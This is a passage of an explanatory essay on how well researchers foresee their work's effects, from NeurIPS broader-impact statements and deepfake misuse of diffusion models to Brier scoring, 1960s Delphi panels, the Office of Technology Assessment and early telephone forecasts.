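# How well technical researchers foresee the effects of their own work

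## What researchers are asked to foresee, and how forecasts are scored

Scientists and engineers have always made claims about how their work will affect the world, and since the 1960s governments, funders and conferences have increasingly wanted those claims in writing. Examples include expert panels' estimated dates for future inventions, environmental impact statements for dams and power stations, and the risk reports that AI companies now issue with new models. All of them depend on the assumption that people close to a piece of research can say something useful about its downstream effects, meaning the uses, misuses, and changes in markets, institutions and daily life that follow after it leaves its authors. This assumption is hard to test because so few of the old predictions are in a form that can be scored.

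For papers submitted in 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a statement of broader impact covering "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", good and bad (NeurIPS, *Call For Papers*, 2020). One of those papers, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, June 2020), described a way of making pictures by training a neural network to remove noise, a little at a time, from an image that starts as pure noise. In a three-paragraph statement, Ho, Jain and Abbeel warned that people can use generative models to fake images and videos of high-profile figures for political purposes, that better models might make fakes harder to detect, and that biased training data could reinforce bias across the internet. The benefits they mentioned were data compression, help with other machine-learning tasks, and creative uses in art, photography and music.

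Diffusion models, as the technique became known, went on to drive most of the well-known image generators. The creative uses arrived, but so did sexualized images of real people, which the statement does not mention. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two public repositories for image models that someone had adapted to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96% targeted identifiable women, and many of the descriptions indicated that the makers wanted sexual images. By early 2026, users no longer needed to adapt a model. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that the chatbot had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in response to user requests.

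In 2019, the firm Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos on the open web and found that 96% were pornographic, all of them depicting women, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. This finding was available in 2020, though it covered only videos, not still pictures, and its relevance is easier to see in hindsight. The three researchers named a real danger but missed the one this finding pointed to. Their forecast can't be scored as good or bad because they didn't state how likely or how large any of the effects would be.

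### Four different predictions

Part of the trouble is that "the effects of your work" bundles together several predictions that call for different knowledge.

The most immediate thing researchers are asked to foresee is whether the work itself will succeed. Ho and colleagues already knew this when they wrote their broader impact statement. On a standard set of small pictures, their model had scored 3.17 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), beating most earlier models. A researcher predicting success at the start of a project draws on knowledge that few others have, and usually learns the answer fairly soon.

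Researchers are also asked to foresee when a capability will exist. This is a forecast of arrival, and its horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it concerns. In 2020, for example, they could sensibly have been asked when software would be able to turn a typed sentence into a convincing photograph. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion brought that much closer in 2022. The timing depended on what rival laboratories did and how much they spent, which no single group of researchers could see.

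A more distant question is who will use the technology and for what, and laboratory expertise helps much less in answering it. Hawkins and colleagues report that the people behind those thousands of adapted models needed as few as 20 pictures of the target, a consumer graphics card and about 15 minutes. Low-rank adaptation, a shortcut for retraining large models that other researchers published only in 2021, made this so easy. Ho and colleagues could not have foreseen this misuse in full without also foreseeing that invention, in a neighbouring line of work, and a website where hobbyists would trade the results.

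The most distant outcome researchers are asked to foresee is how a technology's use affects society. Hawkins and colleagues cite survey evidence that 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and they describe legislators in several countries drafting or passing bans. Outcomes like these depend on law, policing, platform rules and custom, and some take decades to appear. Predictions about use and about society are both forecasts of a technology's effects on people once it exists.

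A forecast becomes less certain with each step it depends on. If a researcher gives each of four steps an 80% chance, provided the previous one has happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. So a good record in predicting which experiments will work is weak evidence of skill in predicting social change.

NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research, but no longer requires a separate section for it. In the guidance for its mandatory checklist, reproduced in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026), it asks authors to point out harms to which there is a "direct path". For example, they should mention that a better image generator could be used to make deepfakes, but need not mention that a generic training algorithm could let people build deepfake models faster.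 This spares authors from speculating about remote consequences, though those may matter more.

### Lists, misses and false alarms

The 2020 statement lists possible effects, and almost all of its predictions use "may", "might" or "can". A claim that something might happen can't be proved wrong by later events, so an author who fears blame for leaving something out can always add another. If an author instead puts 70% on political fakes and 5% on some other harm, readers learn which one to prepare for and can check the forecast later.

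A list can also fail in two opposite ways. A miss is an effect that came and that nobody predicted. A false alarm is a predicted effect that never came. The record of John Finley, a US Army officer who began issuing routine tornado forecasts in 1884, has become a textbook case of why one has to count both. The tally in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page on forecast checking, covers 2,803 forecasts:

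| | Tornado came | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. It would also have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley caught 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms. No single percentage can show whether that was worthwhile, because the answer depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Finley's superiors thought it did a lot. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* recounts that General William Hazen ended the programme in 1887 because he believed such predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes themselves.

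Impact statements involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. A researcher who lists every conceivable harm will miss few, but the likely harms will be hard to pick out from the unlikely ones. Missed harms affect other people, such as the women in the pictures, while false alarms partly affect the researcher, whose work may be delayed or restricted from publication.

Unlike Finley's tornado forecasts, forecasts of a technology's effects can change the outcome they predict. A tornado forecast can only reduce the losses. In March 1948, five days after a storm wrecked 117 aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, two Air Force weathermen recognised the same weather pattern and issued a forecast. A second tornado struck that evening, destroying 35 aircraft and killing nobody. The National Weather Service judges that the damage could have been worse, but the two storms differed,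 so the gap between 117 and 35 does not measure what the forecast saved. With a technology, the people who hear the warning are often the ones whose behaviour it describes. If a warning about political fakes leads companies to block such images, the fakes become rare and the warning looks like a false alarm, although it did what its author hoped.

The usual way to score warnings that people may act on is to make the forecast conditional. For example, a researcher might predict that if developers release a model without filters, a particular harm will occur by a given year. If the condition isn't met, the forecast isn't scored. This is fairer to the forecaster, but some of the most useful warnings never get a score because people heed them.

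### How a forecast earns a score

Take a research manager who must say how likely each of ten projects is to succeed. Four of them eventually do.

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of checked forecasts that came true within the allowed margin. (Meteorologists often use "hit rate" to mean the share of actual events that were forecast, such as the 28 of 51 tornadoes that Finley caught.) If four of ten projects succeed, a manager who predicts success for all ten has a hit rate of 40%. One who predicts ten failures reaches 60% without knowing anything about the projects, because that forecast benefits from the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. A hit rate means little unless it is compared with what the base rate alone would have achieved.

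Probability forecasts can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a manager gives each of ten projects a 70% chance of success and only four succeed, that suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or fewer successes about one time in twenty. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. A manager who gave every project a 40% chance would match the overall success rate exactly, but those forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between projects.

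The Brier score rewards both virtues. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

The manager who says 70% every time adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of the four successes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each of the six failures. The total is 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, and saying the base rate of 40% would score 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the manager did worse than either.

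In the same example, a manager who can partly tell the ten projects apart favours five of them. Three of those five succeed, as does one of the other five.

| What the manager says | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% for every project | 0.33 |
| 100% for the five favourites, 0% for the rest | 0.30 |
| 50% for every project | 0.25 |
| 40% for every project (the base rate) | 0.24 |
| 60% for the five favourites, 20% for the rest | 0.20 |

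The two managers who favour the same five projects have identical judgement, but the one who overstates their confidence scores worse than the base rate, while the one who states it honestly scores best. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, designed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* so that forecasters would not be tempted to misstate their beliefs. Using ten actual rain forecasts, he showed that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency, and that a skilled forecaster can beat it. His original formula adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his published figures are twice those on today's scale. His scores of 0.19 for the forecaster and 0.42 for the constant forecast would now be 0.095 and 0.21.

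The score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which matters for technology because the effects people fear most are often rare. If an event happens once in a thousand cases, always forecasting the correct 0.1% scores about 0.0010, and so does always forecasting zero. Always forecasting 1%, which is ten times too high, scores about 0.0011. A handful of forecasts is too few to tell the three apart, even though they would justify very different precautions.

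### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to apply these measures to the large stock of past predictions. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. His main finding was that he could learn little of value from the historical record. Even a study he commissioned to check the accuracy of past long-range forecasts was too flawed to support major conclusions.

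The most basic obstacle to scoring forecasts is vague wording. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by the year 2000 can be checked against measurements once the checker decides how large an error to allow. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" is harder to score because it doesn't define "reliable". An optimist may say it came true on schedule, while a farmer with a ruined harvest may say it still hasn't. Most claims in impact statements are more like the weather forecast. Vague forecasts can be scored if a judge is named in advance to rule on them later, but Muehlhauser warns that this is often prohibitively expensive.

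Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Vaguer forecasts, such as that something will become "harder to detect" or "more accessible", are likely to be even harder to check.

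Old forecasts mostly leave out the forecaster's confidence or express it in words like "possibly" and "likely", which different readers interpret very differently. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%, so calibration can't be measured without the number.

Past exercises also rarely offer a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extension of the existing trend or a poll of educated laypeople taken at the time. Without one, nobody can tell whether a good score reflects skill or easy questions. As Muehlhauser points out, anyone can build an impressive record by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Finley's tornado forecasts had the same problem, but they could be compared with always forecasting "no tornado", and these exercises allow no equivalent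 comparison.

Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because many exercises had no plan for checking their predictions. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent exercises had apparently never checked the predictions. The 2020 NeurIPS rule likewise required a statement with each paper but set no date for returning to it. Few exercises had different people or methods answer the same questions, and almost none assigned methods at random, so even where one group's forecasts were better, it is hard to say why.

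The evidence is too thin to settle whether long-range forecasting works, and lists of famous blunders or famous successes don't settle it either. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected to treating feasibility as a yes-or-no matter, since some questions are easier than others. Muehlhauser's examples support this. Population follows a slow, well-measured trend, while a forecast of which party will be in power two elections from now is probably close to a guess. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive can sometimes draw on a measured series, such as cost or speed, but forecasts of who would misuse an image generator had at best a single count from the year before.

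## 1964–1967: expert panels and lists of coming inventions

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Olaf Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force, and Theodore Gordon was a consultant there. They asked 82 people to predict developments in science and technology over the next fifty years. They argued that governments were already basing plans that far ahead on guesses, so it made sense to collect guesses systematically from people who knew the subject.

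### How the panels worked

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Its inventors at RAND wanted to avoid face-to-face meetings. In such meetings, Gordon (2016) recalled in *The Delphi Method*, the loudest voice may win over the soundest argument, and people hate to drop an opinion in front of their peers. Gordon also describes a RAND side project that looked for the best way to combine the tips of horse-racing handicappers. Handicappers publish forecasts every day and learn within 24 hours whether they were right, while the people who filled in the 1964 questionnaires would wait years, and often decades, to find out.

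About 150 people received an invitation, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. They included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and nine social scientists. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided them into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel answered each one, so a forecast for the year 2000 could rest on about 15 opinions.

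The science panel's first questionnaire asked the experts to name inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. The replies yielded 49 items. In the second round, each expert divided 100% probability for each item among a series of periods running to 2013 and beyond. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of existing. The median of those years became the panel's forecast, and the quartiles, which bracket the middle half of the answers, gave the range. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

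Gordon and Helmer thought this close enough to call a consensus. In the third round they announced it to the panel and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. This settled ten of the 49 items. They pursued 17 of the other 39, asking people who had given unusually early or late dates for their reasons. The fourth questionnaire set out the majority's view on the unsettled items next to the minority's arguments.

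One of the unsettled items concerned drugs that alter personality:

| Round | What the question asked about | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| 3 | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs with specific psychological effects | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| 4 | The same, leaving out alcohol, to change specific personality characteristics | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

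In about four months, the median forecast moved 67 years earlier. The minority had argued for a late date because research on such drugs had barely begun and public hostility would slow it down, but the group moved in the opposite direction. It is hard to tell whether the experts were learning from one another, because the wording changed twice and the participants also changed. Of everyone who took part in the science panel, 47% answered only one of its four questionnaires. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had narrowed the range of forecasts, and were even less sure why the median had moved.

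Across all the repeated questions, the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width. A narrower range is better only if it still contains the true date. The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round, the median was 1995, with a range of 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehend" meant only responding to printed questions, and the panel settled on 1990, with a range of 1984 to 2000. Machines that could do this came in the 2020s, near the end of the earlier range and well after the end of the final one.

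Even after four rounds, the panelists disagreed widely about distant dates. The gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time until the median date, so an event with a median date of 2000 typically had quartiles of about 1988 and 2024, and a quarter of the panel expected it after 2024. The panelists agreed most closely on space projects due within fifteen years, for which the specialists were working to a timetable.

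### Hits and misses

Looking back, Gordon lists the forecasts he considers on target and the "big misses". Five of them have clear dates in the 1964 report:

| Forecast | Median | Middle half of answers | Gordon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill, or other cheap and simple fertility control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Hit |
| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Hit |
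| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Miss |
| Limited control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Miss |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Miss |

He also credits the panels with foreseeing organ transplants, desalinated sea water and automated translation, but counts as errors their forecasts of people landing on Mars and of a world population below six billion in 2000. The population panel's median for that year was 5.1 billion. Its whole range lay below the curve that Gordon and Helmer got by extending past growth, and its forecast proved too low. The panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short look back published by RAND, put the population at 7.8 billion some 80 years before that date.

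Gordon's list of hits makes the panels look more accurate than they were, because it largely ignores dates. The science panel expected automated translation in the early 1970s, but usable software took decades longer. When Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted only events that happened close to the forecast date, the hit rate was about 16%. Some other forecasts seem to have described things that already existed. One was that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but armies had had the bazooka since 1942.

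Whether the forecast of general immunisation came true depends on how it is read. Gordon calls it a big miss, presumably because no single treatment protects against everything. Mullins notes that vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s, so on a literal reading the forecast was already true when it was made. Gordon and Helmer had anticipated this problem and admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

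### A hundred "very likely" innovations

Herman Kahn, known for his work on nuclear war strategy at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute, which turned to studying the future. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work and became a founding text of the field. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" to arrive before the century ended. Kahn and Wiener did not run rounds of questionnaires or calculate medians. They gave the whole list a single deadline, which makes it easier to check than the 1964 dates.

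Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, did the checking soon after the deadline passed. Eight judges from industry and universities independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a truly remarkable prediction that has come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that has come true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

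A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The rule is strict. If five judges said "Okay" and three said "Not Yet", the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail, even though most of the judges thought it had come true. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had happened, so the 45% is approximate. (Mullins, who could check only 32 of the book's forecasts against dates, found 37.5% correct.)

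The best ratings went to cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to the home, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The four lowest went to human hibernation for short periods, human hibernation for long periods, ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or fewer in each of the other fields. Overall, 45% were correct, but if computing supplied between a tenth and a fifth of the list, the figure for the other fields combined was only about 36–41%.

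### Why computing did better

Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing and communication steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, and could extend those trends. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a Bell Labs summary of the study, suggests Moore's Law as a possible cause. Gordon Moore had pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace.

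The failures partly fit this explanation. Forecasters had no past trend to extend for hibernation, because nobody had ever made a person hibernate. The 1964 panels' record in computing also fits, if the explanation is about hardware. Forecasts that depended on cheap computation did well, but machine translation and the machine with a high IQ needed more than cheaper components and came decades later than predicted.

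Transport is harder to square with Albright's advice to look for "sustained and continuing trends." Travel had been getting faster for decades. In 1939 most people crossed the Atlantic by ship, and thirty years later a jet took about six hours. Kahn and Wiener, writing while travel was still speeding up, expected giant supersonic airliners and personal flying platforms. Then the trend stopped, and by 1999 the crossing was no faster. A forecaster following Albright's advice in 1967 would still have needed a way to tell which of two impressive trends would last.

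Albright argues that in computing, falling costs made further innovation cheaper, which let more people experiment and kept the trend going. In principle, a forecaster could have used this idea in 1967, for example by asking whether each advance in aircraft made the next one cheaper to attempt. But Albright arrived at it after seeing which field had done best, and he had only one list to go on. To test it, someone would have to pick out self-reinforcing trends in advance and then see how they turned out.

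The questions in computing may also have been easier. Businesses were already buying computers in 1967, so predicting that the practice would spread was safer than predicting hibernation. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts on the same hundred items at the time, so there is no baseline for checking whether the computing questions were easier. Kahn and Wiener also couldn't tell from the trend what form cheap computing would take. They expected people to use terminals connected to a large central machine and did not foresee the personal computer.

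### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener introduced the list by saying that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

On the plain reading, they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, but only about 45 did. Muehlhauser calls this extreme overconfidence, and for comparison cites a review in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question were right 70–80% of the time. If every forecast had carried a probability of 92.5%, the Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or about 0.47. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25.

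On the other, milder reading, they agreed with 90–95% of the *opinions*, each of which claimed only "a great likelihood". Muehlhauser suggests this phrase might mean anything from 65% to 90%. Even at 65% for every item, the Brier score is about 0.29, which is worse than assigning 50% to every item.

Muehlhauser favours the plain reading because of a second, shorter list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so if they thought every item on the main list was likelier than every item on the shorter one, they must have given each main-list item a probability above 83%. This assumes that the two lists do not overlap in probability, and "give or take" sounds less exact than that. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying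 to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list headed "very likely". They were overconfident on either reading, though the two readings differ on how much.

### The attack on Delphi, and the defence

By the early 1970s organisations around the world had run hundreds of Delphi studies, and RAND, which had invented the method, published a harsh critique of it with Air Force funding. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies against the professional standards that psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires, and found that the studies failed most of those standards. Investigators seldom defined who counted as an expert, did not sample from any known population, and almost never compared the answers with later events. Sackman called moving from a small group's opinions to a statement about the future "strictly an act of faith".

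He also objected to the feedback, the method's central device. The first round collects independent judgements, but once people know how the others answered, their later answers lean towards the group. Convergence may show only that people dislike standing out. Gordon and Helmer had partly conceded this in 1964, when they wrote that feedback exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a meeting does.

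Sackman's evidence does not fully support his conclusion about the value of expertise. He cites eight sets of expert forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963, which were off by $10 billion on average. Forecasts that repeated the previous year's increase were off by $12 billion. Sackman treats these errors as effectively the same, though the experts' error was a sixth smaller. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, reviewed more comparisons, including one in which 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave remarkably similar forecasts of communication services in the home. That study compared the two groups with each other and not with what happened, so it does not show that they were equally accurate.

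Sackman wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not compare Delphi with rival methods. Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconceptions, but he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the use of expert judgement needed more research. A journal devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975.

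Other defenders claimed less for Delphi. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, described it as a way of structuring group communication, "more of an art than a science", and their handbook ends with a list of pitfalls that includes illusory expertise and overselling. Gordon's position is that a panel's answers represent only that panel's opinion, and that the value lies in the ideas and the arguments behind extreme positions. That is a fair defence of Delphi as a way to think, but it gives up the claim that the predicted dates mean anything, and in 1964 Gordon and Helmer had used those dates to describe the world in 1984 and 2000.

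Their original defence holds up better. They argued that planners will use expert judgement anyway, and that nearly every objection to Delphi applies with more force to a casual conversation among experts. RAND also had some evidence from experiments using questions with known answers, in which feedback made group estimates more accurate. Sackman doubted that this carries over to questions nobody can yet answer, and the experiments could not show that it does.

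### Arrival without effects

Gordon and Helmer wanted to know how technology would affect society, but they mostly collected forecasts of when new technologies would arrive. Most items on the science panel's final list are things expected to become feasible, useful or available by some year. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations is similar. Its entry "pervasive business use of computers" was correct but left out who would gain or lose by it.

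The panels agreed fairly closely on when cheap, simple contraception would be available, but the population panel disagreed much more about how widely people would accept it. Gordon and Helmer judged acceptance the least predictable of the main influences on population. The report's main idea about the contraceptive pill's effects beyond birth rates is in a table of military applications, where Gordon and Helmer suggest that a country might secretly put contraceptives in an enemy's water supply. The table does not mention marriage, careers or women's lives.

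Automation was the main exception. The automation panel forecast that office and service automation would displace a quarter of the workforce, with a median date in the mid-to-late 1970s. Displacement on that scale happened nowhere near that date. A third of the panel expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that measures such as retraining and new kinds of employment would prevent it. One respondent wrote that the level of technology has no bearing on the level of employment. Gordon and Helmer warned that earning a living might one day become a privilege, but they gave no date or probability.

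Better-chosen experts might not have helped. OBrien describes a Delphi study in which 58 senior scientists and science administrators judged how technological change would affect American values. A researcher named Welty later put the same questions to 192 engineering students, and then to 43 sociology students, and neither group's answers differed significantly from the scientists'. Another critic in OBrien's review concluded that Delphi was of little use for social matters, which are far harder to agree on than "a single crisp event such as three dimensional television".

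## 1972–1983: forecasting what technology does to society

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees seeking advice on a scientific programme too often had to ask "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reports that others in Congress felt the same about federal agencies, which brought Congress many of the proposals for new technology and also supplied the experts who testified for those proposals.

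Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science, wanted Congress to have its own advisers. He proposed a board to give members "early warning" of what a technology might do, as Coates recounts in *Technology Assessment in Federal Agencies*. Organised studies of a technology's likely effects on society, usually done for a government, came to be called technology assessment. In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and Daddario became its first director.

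The panels of the 1960s had mostly tried to predict when inventions would arrive. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the U.S. Congress asked the new Office of Technology Assessment for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, covering physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. It also wanted the office to establish cause and effect where possible, and to compare a technology's impacts with those of the alternatives. Forecasting an impact is harder than forecasting an arrival date because the forecaster must also separate the impact from what would have changed anyway.

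### From request to report

A full assessment took one to two years. The office described the steps in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* and, as a flow chart, in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*:

1. OTA staff talked informally with a congressional committee, and its chairman then made a formal request.
2. The staff checked that they had the resources, that they could say something useful, and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan.
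3. The director sent a proposal to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which decided whether to go ahead.
4. The staff chose an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, collected data, and hired contractors for analyses and case studies. The panel met two or three times.
5. Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board authorised its release.
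6. The committee received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the office published the full text.

The staff wanted a wide range of views from an assessment's panel, so they did not push it towards agreement as a Delphi study would. They took responsibility for the conclusions themselves. They also did not recommend particular policies to Congress, because the office's designers wanted it only to inform debates.

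One early assessment, from 1976, covered oil drilling, deepwater ports for supertankers, and floating nuclear power plants off the coasts of New Jersey and Delaware. A newspaper editorial welcomed it as a warning about what could become an unplanned environmental disaster. Oil companies then drilled exploratory wells off New Jersey but never began production, the utility cancelled its floating reactors, and nobody built a deepwater port. Because none of the three projects was completed, nobody could compare the assessment's forecasts with the actual effects.

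That is one reason why it is hard to say how well OTA predicted. Another is that nobody seems to have looked. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress cut off its funding in 1995, and there appears to be no published outcome audit, meaning a comparison of its predictions with what happened. In the 1972 Act, Congress had asked for an annual evaluation of assessment techniques, but not for a return to old reports. The main complaints that the Congressional Research Service lists concern slowness, cost, bias and overlap with other agencies, none of which has much to do with whether the predictions came true. (Environmental impact statements, which US federal agencies have had to write since 1970, did get some audits.)

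One study done outside OTA has been checked informally. In 1982, researchers working for the National Science Foundation predicted that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex, a service that sent pages of text to a screen in the home, by the end of the century. Videotex failed in the United States, and the newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed its service in 1986. But by 2000 about 40% of households had internet access, which served much the same purposes. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* praises the study's picture of life with such a service. The study was impressive in predicting how people would use the technology, though it was wrong about which technology they would use. But it is a single report, and people remember it partly because it aged well. Coates counts 43 technology assessments that the same foundation funded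 between 1971 and 1977, and nobody has published an evaluation of how accurate those were as a group.

### The record from 1890 to 1940

The best evidence from the period on whether people can forecast effects came from much older predictions. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared 1,556 predictions that Americans had made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. That standard is fairly generous, since it gives credit to predictions that were still unfulfilled in 1976, more than 35 years after the last forecast was made.

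Wise also found that predictions of the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions of technical change. The gap was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it could still be small. If the 1,556 predictions had split evenly between the two kinds, with a little under half of them right, a gap of about five percentage points would have been enough to reach significance. The finding is good evidence that effects were harder to predict, but it does not show that predicting them was hopeless.

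Some of the gap may come from how the predictions are scored. It is easy to see whether people fly across the Atlantic, but checking a prediction that cars would empty city centres means deciding how much of the emptying the cars caused, so a strict judge may give no credit to a forecast that was roughly right.

More surprisingly, predictions of no change did only about as well as predictions of change, even though no change is usually the more common outcome. But few people publish a prediction that things will stay the same unless someone else is predicting a major change, so the published ones probably concern cases where the outcome was in doubt.

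Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field. Wise concluded that one expert, or non-expert, appeared to be as good a predictor as another, which is awkward for researchers who have to describe the effects of their own work.

Armstrong (1980) interpreted Wise's study slightly more favorably to experts, even though he was arguing in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* that expertise beyond a minimal level is of little use in forecasting change and that clients should hire the cheapest expert they can find. He listed it as one of three studies in which experts did a little better, and wrote that people with experience in the relevant field "seemed to do slightly better" than outsiders. Both interpretations could be right if the specialists scored slightly higher, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Either way, the advantage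 was too small to help anyone choose between two forecasters.

Most of Armstrong's other evidence is less relevant, covering stock prices, football scores and the length of patients' stays in mental hospitals. The closest match is a 1950 study in which 26 experts in the social and natural sciences forecast 123 events in their fields. Those with more expertise were slightly more accurate. Forecasting tournaments have since tested the value of expertise with much better-designed questions.

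Armstrong thought experts did poorly because they look for evidence that confirms their view and neglect evidence against it. He cited an experiment in which physical scientists did this as much as psychologists. He advised asking at least three independent experts, preferably six to ten, and favoring those with no involvement in the matter, which would make a technology's inventors the least preferred people to ask about it.

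### Running an assessment backwards

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and colleagues at MIT reviewed what people had written about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War to determine which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. Pool's book on the subject, *Forecasting the Telephone*, appeared in 1983. In this kind of study, called a retrospective technology assessment, researchers take a technology whose effects are already known and ask what a well-informed observer could have foreseen. Coates and Finn edited a similar study of the 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable, *A Retrospective Technology Assessment* (1979).

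Elon University has published a collection of early telephone predictions that draws partly on Pool's book. The table combines some of those with others from the same period:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell, 1878 | Wires would join homes and shops through a central office, and later join cities | Right |
| William Preece, British Post Office, 1878 | Britain had less need of telephones than America, because it had plenty of messengers | Wrong |
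| Thomas Lockwood, Bell System, 1891 | Callers needed a human operator to connect them | Wrong |
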